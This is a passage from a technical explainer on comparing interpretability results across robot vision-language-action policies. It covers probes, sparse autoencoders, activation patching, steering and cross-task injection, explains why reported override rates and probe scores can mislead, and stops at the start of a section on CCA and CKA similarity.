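# Comparing interpretability findings across robot policy models: within-model replication, shared external variables, and CKA or CCA similarity

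## Robot policy models and why their internals cannot be compared directly

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor data into movement commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by taking a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recorded robot movements until it outputs actions for a camera image and a written instruction. Interpretability researchers study how these networks produce actions, usually examining one or two networks at a time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) lists six other studies that altered the internals of a VLA. Three worked on a single architecture, and none worked on more than three.

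Suppose a group has found a direction, which is a list of 1,024 numbers, inside one policy. Adding it to the policy's internal state makes the arm reach for the object on the left, whatever the instruction was. Someone who works with a different policy asks whether that one "has the same thing". The list can't be added to the second policy's state, which holds 4,096 numbers at each position. Padding the list with zeros would make the addition possible but meaningless, because nothing connects the first number in one network with the first number in the other. The question is still reasonable, but wording it more exactly takes some knowledge of how the models work.

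### From camera image to action

OpenVLA is the closest to an ordinary language model. Two pretrained vision encoders turn each patch of the camera image into a vector, and a small network called the projector maps these vectors into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The language model processes them in one sequence with the tokens (word pieces) of the instruction and produces seven numbers for the next movement: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper.

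OpenVLA is built on the language model Llama, so it outputs movements as tokens. It divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 spare tokens, so the bins replace the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary. The model generates an action one token at a time, which is slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports a third of a second for a single action on an A100 GPU. The paper introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the output layer with a small network that computes continuous action values directly, for eight time steps in one forward pass. Training minimises the absolute difference between these values and the demonstrated ones (L1 regression).

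$\pi_{0.5}$, X-VLA, SmolVLA and the GR00T models use flow matching instead. In training, take a demonstrated chunk of actions $x_1$ and a chunk of random noise $x_0$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network takes the mixture, the image and the instruction as input and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity for a few steps to produce an action chunk.

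A separate, smaller transformer called the action expert often produces the robot's actions. The term goes back to *$\pi_0$* (2024), which has 3.3 billion parameters, 300 million of them in the expert. Models differ greatly in how the expert gets information from the vision-language part. In the successor model, *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the two parts run side by side and share attention, so action positions can draw on image and text positions. Information flows only from the vision-language part to the expert. Changing the expert's activations can therefore affect the vision-language part only through the arm's movements, which change the next camera image.

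SmolVLA, a small model that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) designed to run on consumer hardware, alternates two kinds of expert layer. In cross-attention layers, the action positions attend to the vision-language part, and in self-attention layers they attend only to each other. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, four additional layers process the output of a frozen vision-language model's 12th layer, and a 16-layer diffusion transformer then generates the actions, again with alternating attention. The later GR00T N1.7 has a different backbone and 32 alternating layers in its action part. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) report in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that, by default, N1.7 attends to the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer. *X-VLA* describes a shared transformer conditioned on soft prompts, which are separate learnable embeddings for each source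 of robot data.

ACT takes no language input, which makes it useful as a control. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct demonstrated action chunks using a compact code, and it is much smaller than the VLAs.

Most of the sizes below come from Grant and colleagues. OpenVLA's depth and width come from *ROCKET* (2026), and the two widths of $\pi_{0.5}$ come from Black and colleagues.

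| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3B | 18 in each part | 2,048 (vision-language), 1,024 (expert) | Flow matching, 10 steps |
| OpenVLA | 7B | 32 | 4,096 | Discrete tokens |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | 32 | 4,096 | L1 regression, one pass |
| X-VLA | 0.9B | 24 | 1,024 | Flow matching |
| SmolVLA (LIBERO checkpoint) | 450M | 32 in each part | 960 (vision-language), 480 (expert) | Flow matching, 10 steps |
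| GR00T N1.5 | 3B | 12 + 4 + 16 | Varies by part | Flow matching, 4 steps |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2B backbone | 32 in the action part | – | Flow matching |
| ACT | 80M | – | – | Variational autoencoder |

Even models with the same name can differ in layer count and width. The main SmolVLA of Shukor and colleagues keeps only the first 16 layers of its language model, and its expert is three quarters as wide as the language model. The checkpoint in the table has 32 layers, and its expert is half as wide as its language model.

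### The LIBERO benchmark

Most comparisons between these models use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a Franka Panda arm at a table. It has four suites of ten tasks, and Kim and colleagues train on 500 demonstrations per suite. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal within one shared scene. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. The score is the share of rollouts that succeed. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in which the policy's actions change what its cameras record next.

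The choice of LIBERO suite affects what an interpretability study can find. In LIBERO-Goal, the table looks the same in all ten tasks, so a policy can distinguish them only by the instruction. In LIBERO-Object, a policy may be able to guess the task from the objects on the table. The same model can therefore appear to ignore language in one suite but not in the other. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate OpenVLA-OFT for each suite, so "OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO" can refer to four different sets of weights.

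High scores are limited evidence that a policy is robust. OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% and the original OpenVLA 76.5%, but OpenVLA drops to 0% when the objects are moved slightly, according to a robustness benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. To produce a chunk of 50 actions, the expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 50 positions, in each of 18 layers, at each of 10 flow-matching steps, for a total of 9,000 vectors.

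In a transformer these vectors have a convenient structure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, writes the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feed-forward}\big(x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)\big).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers usually use "the activation at layer 12" to mean this total after layer 12.

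A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a quantity out of activations. For example, one could record the expert's activations over many rollouts, note the gripper command at each moment and fit a linear regression that predicts the command from the activations. Grant and colleagues do this for every dimension of the action. If the regression predicts well on new data, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but this doesn't show that the policy uses it.

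With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody has to choose the quantity beforehand. It is a network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The version in Grant and colleagues computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b,$$

where TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary is four or eight times as wide as the activation, so a 1,024-wide layer gets 4,096 or 8,192 features. In a robot policy one of them might be active whenever the gripper closes on a bowl. The label comes from a person or a scoring rule afterwards, and Grant and colleagues admit that some of their features turn out to be general motor patterns with no clean meaning.

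Activation patching changes the computation. Take the instruction "pick up the left plate" and a corrupted copy with "right" in place of "left". Run the policy on both and save the activations. Then run the corrupted version again, but at one layer $\ell$ put in the activation from the clean run, and see how much some measure $M$ of the output changes:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

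Wulff and Cangelosi patch directional words this way on recorded observations. Grant and colleagues extend patching to whole rollouts. They record a policy's activations during task A, then use them to overwrite its activations at each time step while it faces the scene of task B. Both procedures are called patching, but they measure different things because errors in a rollout can build up and the arm can end up somewhere new.

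Steering means adding or scaling a direction in activation space, for example $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, to change behaviour in a chosen way. In an early version of this, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed how fast and how high an arm moved by fixing the values of selected neurons. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used a linear controller that can change which object $\pi_{0.5}$ picks up, which is similar to the left-object direction in the example above. The intervention effect is the change in output or behaviour that patching or steering causes.

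### Neuron 417 and layer 12

A neuron in one robot policy model cannot be matched to a neuron in another by its index. Differences in width are one obstacle, but a larger one remains even when two networks have identical shapes. Swapping neurons 417 and 418 of a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. The numbering is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect it to match between two separate training runs.

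The residual stream's coordinates are even more arbitrary. In a network with RMS normalisation, such as Llama 2, one can rotate everything the layers write into the stream and apply the inverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it (after moving the normalisation's scale factors into those matrices). The outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now holds a mixture of the original ones. The rotation preserves distances and angles between activations, which is one reason to compare geometry rather than coordinates. SAE features have the same problem. Grant and colleagues point out that each of their SAEs gives its model a separate feature space, so feature 2,000 in one model is unrelated to feature 2,000 in another.

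Closely related models are an exception. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA's weights, and fine-tuning adds only low-rank updates to them, so neuron 417 in one is a reasonable first guess for the counterpart of neuron 417 in the other. If two policies share a frozen backbone, the neurons in that backbone are the same. $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA are not related in either way.

Layers have an order, but the same layer number can mark different relative depths in different models. Layer 12 is two thirds of the way through $\pi_{0.5}$ and a bit over a third of the way through OpenVLA, so a common workaround is to compare relative depth. *LatentLens* (2026) places six vision-language models of very different sizes on a scale from 0 for the input to 1 for the final layer. This is reasonable for a plain stack of similar layers but works badly for a policy with several parts. Vision-language processing ends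 and action generation begins exactly halfway through the 32 layers of GR00T N1.5, whereas halfway through OpenVLA is the middle of Llama 2. Where cross-attention and self-attention alternate, even neighbouring layers do different jobs.

Implementation differences can also change what an intervention does. To alter a layer's output, a researcher usually attaches code at the point where that output passes. SmolVLA's implementation bypasses this point by calling the pieces of each layer directly, so Grant and colleagues had to attach their code to the feed-forward output instead. As a result, "zeroing a layer" removes the whole running total in X-VLA, but in SmolVLA it removes only what the feed-forward block adds to that total. A reader comparing the two results could easily mistake this difference for greater robustness in SmolVLA.

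### What language models make easy

The methods above come mostly from research on language models and rely on properties that VLAs partly lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven of these properties, which it calls conveniences. It sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and finds that each type lacks between two and six of them. It warns that the methods can fail unnoticed, because they still produce plausible numbers that no longer mean what they did in a language model.

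Its abstract names five properties of language models, each of which is missing from at least one model in the table. A language model has one residual stream, while $\pi_{0.5}$ has two of different widths. A language model also has one unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into word probabilities and which researchers also apply to earlier layers to see which word is emerging. OpenVLA-OFT has replaced that matrix with an action head. A language model's layers are all of one kind, unlike those of SmolVLA or GR00T. It needs a single forward pass per output, where flow matching takes 4 or 10, so a researcher has to decide at which step to read or patch. The fifth property is a target token that anyone can check. "Paris" is the right answer when a language model is asked for the capital of France, but many different arm movements will pick up a plate. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore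 score against the demonstrated action, and they note that this shows whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions, success fell to 0% at every layer except the last. OpenVLA represents actions as tokens, so small errors push a value into the wrong bin and then compound over seven tokens. The same intervention worked in OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone and width. A study of OpenVLA alone could therefore have wrongly attributed the failure to the SAE.

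### Three meanings of "the same finding"

So what might the colleague be asking about the left-object direction?

Robot policy models can perhaps be compared by whether they contain the same information. A probe on each model's activations could test this by predicting whether the target object is on the left. The claim that the models share this information is the easiest to support but also the weakest. The object's position is visible in the camera image, so the probe will succeed on any network that retains it, including one whose actions never depend on it.

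A stronger reading is that the activations have the same geometry. One can test this by showing both policies the same hundred scenes and checking whether scenes that lie close together in one model's activation space also lie close together in the other's. This test compares the whole pattern of distances between scenes, and left versus right may be a small part of that pattern. Two models could therefore agree well overall and still differ in the one distinction the colleague cares about.

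The third reading is that the same intervention has the same effect, so that pushing each model's activations along its own left-object direction makes both arms go left. This reading must hold if a finding from one robot is to be used to control another. Whether it holds depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation, which neither a probe nor a geometry score measures. The readings can also give different results in practice. Wulff and Cangelosi report that changing directional words in GR00T N1.7 had some of the largest causal effects in their study while barely changing the geometry.

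None of these comparisons requires matching neurons. The simplest design is within-model replication, in which researchers run the same experiment separately in each model and compare the conclusions rather than the activations. Grant and colleagues did this when they substituted SAE reconstructions in both OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Researchers can also relate each model's activations or behaviour to a shared external variable, a quantity measured outside every model, such as the position of the gripper. Or they can score the similarity of the activations directly, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most. CKA takes a matrix from each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and measures how alike the two matrices are on a scale from 0 to 1.

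## Tying each model to the same quantity in the world

The height of a gripper above the table is the same quantity whichever network controls the arm. A researcher can therefore compare two policies by relating each one separately to that height, without aligning their activations with each other.

Call the shared external variable $z$. It can be gripper position, the pose of an object, contact, the phase of the task, or success. For each model $m$, record the activations $h_m$ along with $z$ and fit a separate probe,

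$$\hat z = w_m^\top h_m + b_m.$$

Score the probe on data that the fit did not use. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Then alter the activations in each model, for example by adding a multiple of $w_m$, let the robot move, and measure how far $z$ shifts:

$$\Delta z_m = \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{intervention in } m] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{no intervention}].$$

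The vectors $w_m$ have different lengths in different models, but the comparison uses only the scores and the shifts in $z$, and a shift of 3 cm means the same thing in OpenVLA as in $\pi_{0.5}$.

The design involves both fitting probes and altering activations, but only altering activations shows whether someone can use a finding to change what a robot does. A good probe score doesn't even show which way to push the activations. In an experiment on OpenVLA-OFT described below, a probe recovered gripper height with an $R^2$ of 0.94, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction lowered the gripper instead of raising it.

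### Observability and controllability

Buurmeijer and colleagues define both halves formally, borrowing two terms from control theory. A feature $\xi$ assigns a value to a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the robot observed and did. The feature is observable at layer $\ell$ if a single function recovers it from the activations for every input:

$$f_\ell(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau).$$

It is controllable to a target set $\mathcal C$ if a single function $g_\ell$, applied to the layer's output, always produces a trajectory $\tilde\tau$ with $\xi(\tilde\tau) \in \mathcal C$. Here $x_\ell$ is the average of the layer's vectors over all token positions. The function must be the same for every rollout, because we would learn little about the layer from an adjustment worked out separately for each one. No trained model meets either definition exactly, so they report the probe's accuracy and how often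 the robot's behaviour lands in $\mathcal C$.

Both functions are linear in practice. If the probe's prediction $\hat\xi$ falls below the lower bound $\xi_{\min}$, the controller adds the smallest vector that lifts the prediction to the bound,

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ holds the probe's weights. It does the reverse above the upper bound and nothing in between. This guarantees that the prediction ends up in range. It guarantees nothing about the arm.

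For the reading half, they probed $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$-FAST (a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs action tokens) on LIBERO, which is simulated, and on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. They probed OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another real-robot collection. The probes recovered gripper position easily in every case, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00. Movement commands were harder to recover, and their scores fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID. This drop was larger than any difference between architectures.

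In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Buurmeijer and colleagues wrote that linear probes separate action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA but recover them accurately from $\pi_{0.5}$. The current paper no longer draws this contrast, and its set-up could not support it. OpenVLA processed different recordings, with one camera image and no robot state, and its probes predicted single-step commands, while the probes on the other models predicted averages over a chunk. Any of these differences could change OpenVLA's score regardless of its architecture.

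The interventions cover fewer models. In $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, pushing along the probe direction for vertical movement changed the commanded vertical movement roughly in proportion to the push. This compares two ways of generating actions, but it measures the command, not where the arm ended up. Only $\pi_{0.5}$ was tested in full rollouts. On a real robot, the controller raised the share of grasps that took a full coffee mug by its handle from 14% to 74%. In simulation, it raised the share that took a wine bottle by its base from 28% to 73%. The paper doesn't intervene on OpenVLA, so it doesn't compare intervention effects between OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, although readers of the workshop abstract might expect it to.

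### Quantities that depend on the next action

Many quantities that matter in robotics lie slightly in the future. Whether the mug is in the air now matters less than whether it will be in the air after the next eight actions, and that depends on which actions the robot takes. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, build this into the definition. Their quantity of interest $\psi$ is any number one can compute from the physical state $x$. If $F_{\mathbf u}(x)$ is the state after the robot executes the action chunk $\mathbf u$, the probe has to predict

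$$\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x)) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(\mathbf u)\rangle,$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's activation. The direction $\gamma_\psi$ now varies with the action. An ordinary probe is the special case in which nothing moves.

Jeong and colleagues build $\gamma_\psi$ from the signature of the action path, a list of integrals over the chunk. The first entries add up each command over time. Later entries also record the order of commands, which the totals miss. For example, a car that turns and then drives ends up in a different place from one that drives and then turns. They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, some finite representation supports such probes for several quantities at once, to any accuracy. The proof does not establish whether any trained VLA has such a representation, so they tested OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO-10 task in which the robot puts two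 mugs on two plates.

Ordinary rollouts only show what happened after the action the policy chose. To test other actions, Jeong and colleagues saved the simulator's state at 404 moments and ran 32 different chunks from each. On held-out episodes, a static probe recovered the white mug's current height with an $R^2$ of 0.96. When used to forecast the height after the chunk, the same probe reached only 0.64, and adding the action-dependent term raised this to 0.95.

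For steering, they first consider an idealised policy in which a push of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each chunk by $e^{\alpha\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x))}$. The expected outcome then cannot fall, because its slope is a variance:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\psi] = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha[\psi] \ge 0.$$

A trained action head has no such structure. They therefore used the chain rule to combine the derivative of the quantity with respect to the action chunk, which the probe supplies, with the derivative of the chunk with respect to the activation, which they measured on the model's action head. They compared the resulting direction with the static probe's direction and with the gradient from the simulator, which is the best local direction available. The table gives the median change in millimetres between the strongest push down and the strongest push up, with every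 direction scaled to the same displacement.

| Quantity | Probe combined with action head | Static probe direction | Simulator gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.8 | −4.2 | +9.5 |
| White mug height | +12.9 | −2.2 | +12.9 |
| Closeness of white mug to its plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | +12.3 |
| Closeness of yellow-and-white mug to its plate | +12.2 | +3.5 | +12.4 |

The static direction pushed four of the seven tested quantities the wrong way. The combined direction worked at 138 of 140 held-out states. Over a longer run of 2.4 seconds, with the push recomputed at each new chunk, the gripper ended 20 cm from the white mug when pushed away from it, 11.8 cm with no push, and 9 cm when pushed towards it. Pushing towards the yellow-and-white mug bent the path by a few centimetres, but the policy still went for the white mug first.

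This experiment covers one model on one task, so it does not yet compare architectures, but it is the best template for doing so. Someone could repeat it in $\pi_{0.5}$ and compare the results in millimetres. The static probe's failures show why comparing $R^2$ values would not be a substitute.

### Events and failures as the shared variable

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses moments in the rollout to decide which SAE features to test. An algorithm reduces the gripper's path to the few waypoints needed to redraw it with straight lines. These waypoints tend to fall where the movement changes, for example at a grasp or a release. The method groups similar waypoints into events, drops events that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, and scores features highly if their activation spikes or steps up or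 down at an event. The events depend only on the robot's movement and the camera images, so the same method works for OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. The method misses anything that leaves the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

Jin and colleagues then set one feature at a time to zero and measured success on LIBERO. The table shows results for OpenVLA's last layer and layer 11 of each part of $\pi_{0.5}$.

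| Site | No change | Top event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features whose activity is timed to an event matter more than features that are merely active. In the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, removing almost any highly active feature makes the policy fail, so selecting features by their timing adds nothing. Some of this difference may come from the autoencoders. OpenVLA's has 32,768 features and the expert's has 1,024, so removing one feature may remove a much larger share of the activation in the expert.

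Success rates also don't measure how the movement changed. When Jin and colleagues amplified single features in the expert by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another, but every trial still succeeded, so a success rate would have shown no effect. One of the two features came from the random sample rather than the event ranking, which is a reason for caution about how much the ranking contributes in $\pi_{0.5}$.

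Failure is a popular choice of $z$ because every benchmark records it. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, predict failure from OpenVLA's SAE features before the robot reaches a state it cannot recover from. *SAFE* (2025) describes a "failure zone" in the activations of $\pi_0$-FAST, a region that failing rollouts enter across different tasks. But two failures can have little in common. In the real-robot benchmark *PhAIL* (2026), ACT dropped objects outside the workspace in 5.7% of operations and never triggered a safety stop. SmolVLA dropped objects in 4.9% of operations but triggered a safety stop in 12.2% of episodes. Probes for "failure" would therefore learn to detect different things in these two models.

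Researchers can also compare only the models' outputs, without using activations. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tests which properties of the motor commands predict failure in ACT, VQ-BeT, which picks actions from a learned discrete codebook, and Diffusion Policy, which removes noise from continuous actions step by step. Each property's score is the chance that it ranks a failed episode above a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. How often the commands reverse direction predicted failure in VQ-BeT (0.93), Diffusion Policy (0.79) and ACT (0.91). Jerk, or how quickly acceleration changes, predicted it well in VQ-BeT (0.88), moderately in ACT (0.69) and not at all in Diffusion Policy (0.41).

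Gupta attributes the differences in jerk to how each policy generates its actions. The contrast between VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy supports this fairly well, because both ran on the same task from the same random seeds. ACT ran on a different task with 14 joints, so its middle ranking could be due to the task, as Gupta partly concedes. The study includes neither OpenVLA nor a flow-matching policy, and its "universal" failure predictor is based on three models. The study can show that two architectures fail differently, but not where inside them the difference arises.

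### Injecting one task's activations into another

In the largest intervention study of this kind, Grant and colleagues use the arm's movement as the shared variable. Their cross-task injection copies activations from task A into the policy throughout a rollout of task B, while the policy receives B's scene and instruction. In $\pi_{0.5}$, they overwrite layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions. The injected activations override both the camera input and the instruction if the arm moves as in A, but have little control over the arm if it still carries out B.

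To decide which happened, they compare the direction of the injected run's action with the actions from normal runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{B}).$$

Their main override rate is the share of cases with $\Delta_t > 0.05$, excluding ties, where $\Delta_t$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the rate was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes, and task B succeeded in only 2.6% of them.

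To check whether any large disturbance might push the policy into some familiar movement, they replaced the saved activations with random directions of the same length. Over 50 episodes the arm's actions were as close to B's as to A's, a 50% override rate, and a repeat with 200 episodes gave 45.5%. Task B failed in all 50 episodes, so failure at B is not evidence that A has taken over. They ran this control only on $\pi_{0.5}$. In a second control, they shuffled the saved time steps so that the activations arrived in the wrong order, and the override rate fell only from 100% to 87%. A high rate therefore does not require the robot to perform A's movements in sequence.

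They then repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm, using a $\pi_{0.5}$ that they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they instructed the arm to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected activations from stacking blocks, it stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. It reached for the toy every time but sometimes failed to grip it. The arm never did the wrong task without injection, and did so once in 48 trials when they injected random directions.

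Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording and injected again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order. They conclude that the policy stores a "coordinate-bound motor program" and offer this as the reason VLAs fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

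The result supports less than that, because of where they injected. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18, so overwriting them leaves no later layer that could take the new scene into account. In a flow-matching policy the action is $a = \epsilon + V$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $V$ is the sum of the predicted velocities. Overwriting the last layers fixes $V$ at its value from the recording, whatever the camera shows:

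$$a^{\text{injected}} = \epsilon^{\text{new}} + V^{A} = a^{A} + (\epsilon^{\text{new}} - \epsilon^{A}).$$

On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues also reused the recorded noise, which makes the last term zero. They confirm in simulation that the output then matches the recorded action exactly. During injection, the arm was in effect replaying recorded commands, which would send it to the old coordinates wherever the object is now.

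The 50 out of 50 result is evidence about the injected activations, not about how $\pi_{0.5}$ normally finds objects. Without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also describes a policy that chose the wrong target but tracked it when it was displaced, which a fixed program could not do. A more informative test would inject only at an early layer and leave the later layers free to use the new scene.

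### The measure decides the ranking

Grant and colleagues ran cross-task injection on all five VLAs in their study. The ranking of these models from most to least overridden depends heavily on how one counts.

| Model | Ties excluded | Ties included | Measure with ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | Gripper velocity |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | Action cosine |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 99.6% | 99.6% | Action cosine |
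| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | Action cosine |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | One verdict per episode |

X-VLA ranks first when ties are excluded. When they are included, it drops to third, level with SmolVLA, or to fourth if ranked by action cosine. It drops because 60% of its steps are ties, meaning the injected action was about equally close to both tasks, compared with 0.3% of steps for $\pi_{0.5}$. X-VLA's headline figure of 99.8% covers only the other 40% of its steps, and 99.8% of 40% is about the 39.5% in the table.

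GR00T N1.5's figure is 57.0% when measured by action cosine and 6.7% when measured by the direction the gripper moved. An action includes movement through space, rotation and an open-or-close command, so its cosine can favour task A while the gripper travels somewhere else. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of where the arm goes. The two figures also come from different numbers of episodes, 270 and 180.

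Even within one model, the result can depend on how behavior is measured. Grant and colleagues also compared whole gripper paths using dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths in time before measuring the distance between them. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Goal, 98.9% of episodes looked like task A by cosine and 90.7% by path shape. On LIBERO-10, the figures were 95.8% and 45.8%. They attribute the larger gap to LIBERO-10's longer tasks, where injection often cuts a rollout short and makes its path artificially similar to a shorter one. That is plausible, but they have only 24 episodes on LIBERO-10, and it is equally possible that the arm starts on A's path and later leaves it.

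SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one that injected into the action expert (78.6%) and one that injected into the vision-language part (25.6%). The figure for $\pi_{0.5}$ comes from the expert alone, so 78.6% is the fairer comparison, though still an unequal one because the injection in SmolVLA replaces only the feed-forward output. Grant and colleagues advise comparing models within one measure. But in their abstract they compare 99.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ with 52.1% for SmolVLA and attribute the gap to SmolVLA's alternating layers, although much of it comes from the averaging.

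### What else can produce a difference between models

A probe may score well because of its own flexibility. A linear probe has 4,096 weights on OpenVLA and 1,024 on the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, and with a few hundred examples the wider probe can fit noise more easily. Jeong and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only the leading principal components of the activations and by holding out whole episodes, since neighbouring frames of one rollout are nearly identical. A control task is a more direct check, in which the same probe is trained on the same activations with arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence about the model. Yang and Mokalla run a similar check in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They predict failures of $\pi_{0.5}$ from the confidence of probes for movement direction,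 and they find that probes trained on random labels don't give the same signal.

Probe scores for robot state can be misleading when policies receive different inputs. If a policy receives the gripper's position as an input, a probe that recovers the position may only be reading a copy of that input. A policy that receives only images has to infer the position, yet it will probably score lower. A probe trained directly on each policy's inputs gives a baseline for measuring how much the activations add.

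Some variables mostly reflect elapsed time. A successful rollout ends early, while a failed one tends to run until the time limit, so activations from late time steps come mainly from failures. A probe that has learned only to tell early time steps from late ones can therefore appear to predict failure. Grant and colleagues report a score of 0.97 for predicting success from OpenVLA-OFT's activations (guessing scores 0.5) and an average $R^2$ of 0.87 for predicting episode length. Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline that uses only the task and the time step, since each task has a typical duration. This objection applies less to the failure zone in *SAFE*, because in the rollout shown there, the activations entered the zone when the robot dropped a pot partway through.

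Action formats also differ. In the versions that Grant and colleagues tested, $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs 50 actions at a time, GR00T N1.5 outputs 16 and OpenVLA-OFT outputs 8. ACT outputs 100, as joint positions for two arms. An average over 50 commands is smoother than a single command and may be easier or harder to predict, whatever the model represents. Different units can also mislead. Gupta reports a mean jerk of 21.6 for VQ-BeT and 0.054 for ACT, but VQ-BeT's actions are positions in pixels and ACT's are joint commands. Converting all actions to gripper movement in centimetres per second solves the unit problem for most arms.

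Comparing interventions across models requires a common scale for their strength. A shift of 3 cm in one model and 1 cm in another may only mean that the first model received a stronger push. Activations also tend to grow in size from layer to layer, which Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest as one reason a fixed push has less effect in late layers. Jeong and colleagues set each push as a percentage of the activation's length. This is a reasonable convention, but 4% may not be an equally strong push in two networks, so it's safer to report the whole curve of $\Delta z$ against strength.

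Finally, each model usually generates its own test data. Jin and colleagues collected activations from each policy's own rollouts, in which OpenVLA succeeded 68% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ about 97%. The activations therefore come from different situations, with many more failures in OpenVLA's data. This affects $R^2$ even when two probes are equally accurate. With a typical error of 1 cm, $R^2$ is 0.96 if gripper height has a standard deviation of 5 cm in the data, but only 0.75 if the standard deviation is 2 cm. Reporting the error in centimetres helps, and so does feeding the same recorded images to every model. For interventions in full rollouts, the models can share the same images only at the first step, because the robots then move differently and their cameras record different scenes. At most, every model can start from the same layouts and random seeds.

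## How CCA and CKA turn two sets of activations into a score

CCA and CKA compare two policies without requiring a researcher to choose an external variable, such as gripper height. The researcher feeds the same inputs to both models, records their activations and computes one number for how closely the two sets correspond. This score depends heavily on which differences between activations the formula cancels out, and CCA and CKA cancel out different ones.

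### Two matrices with matching rows

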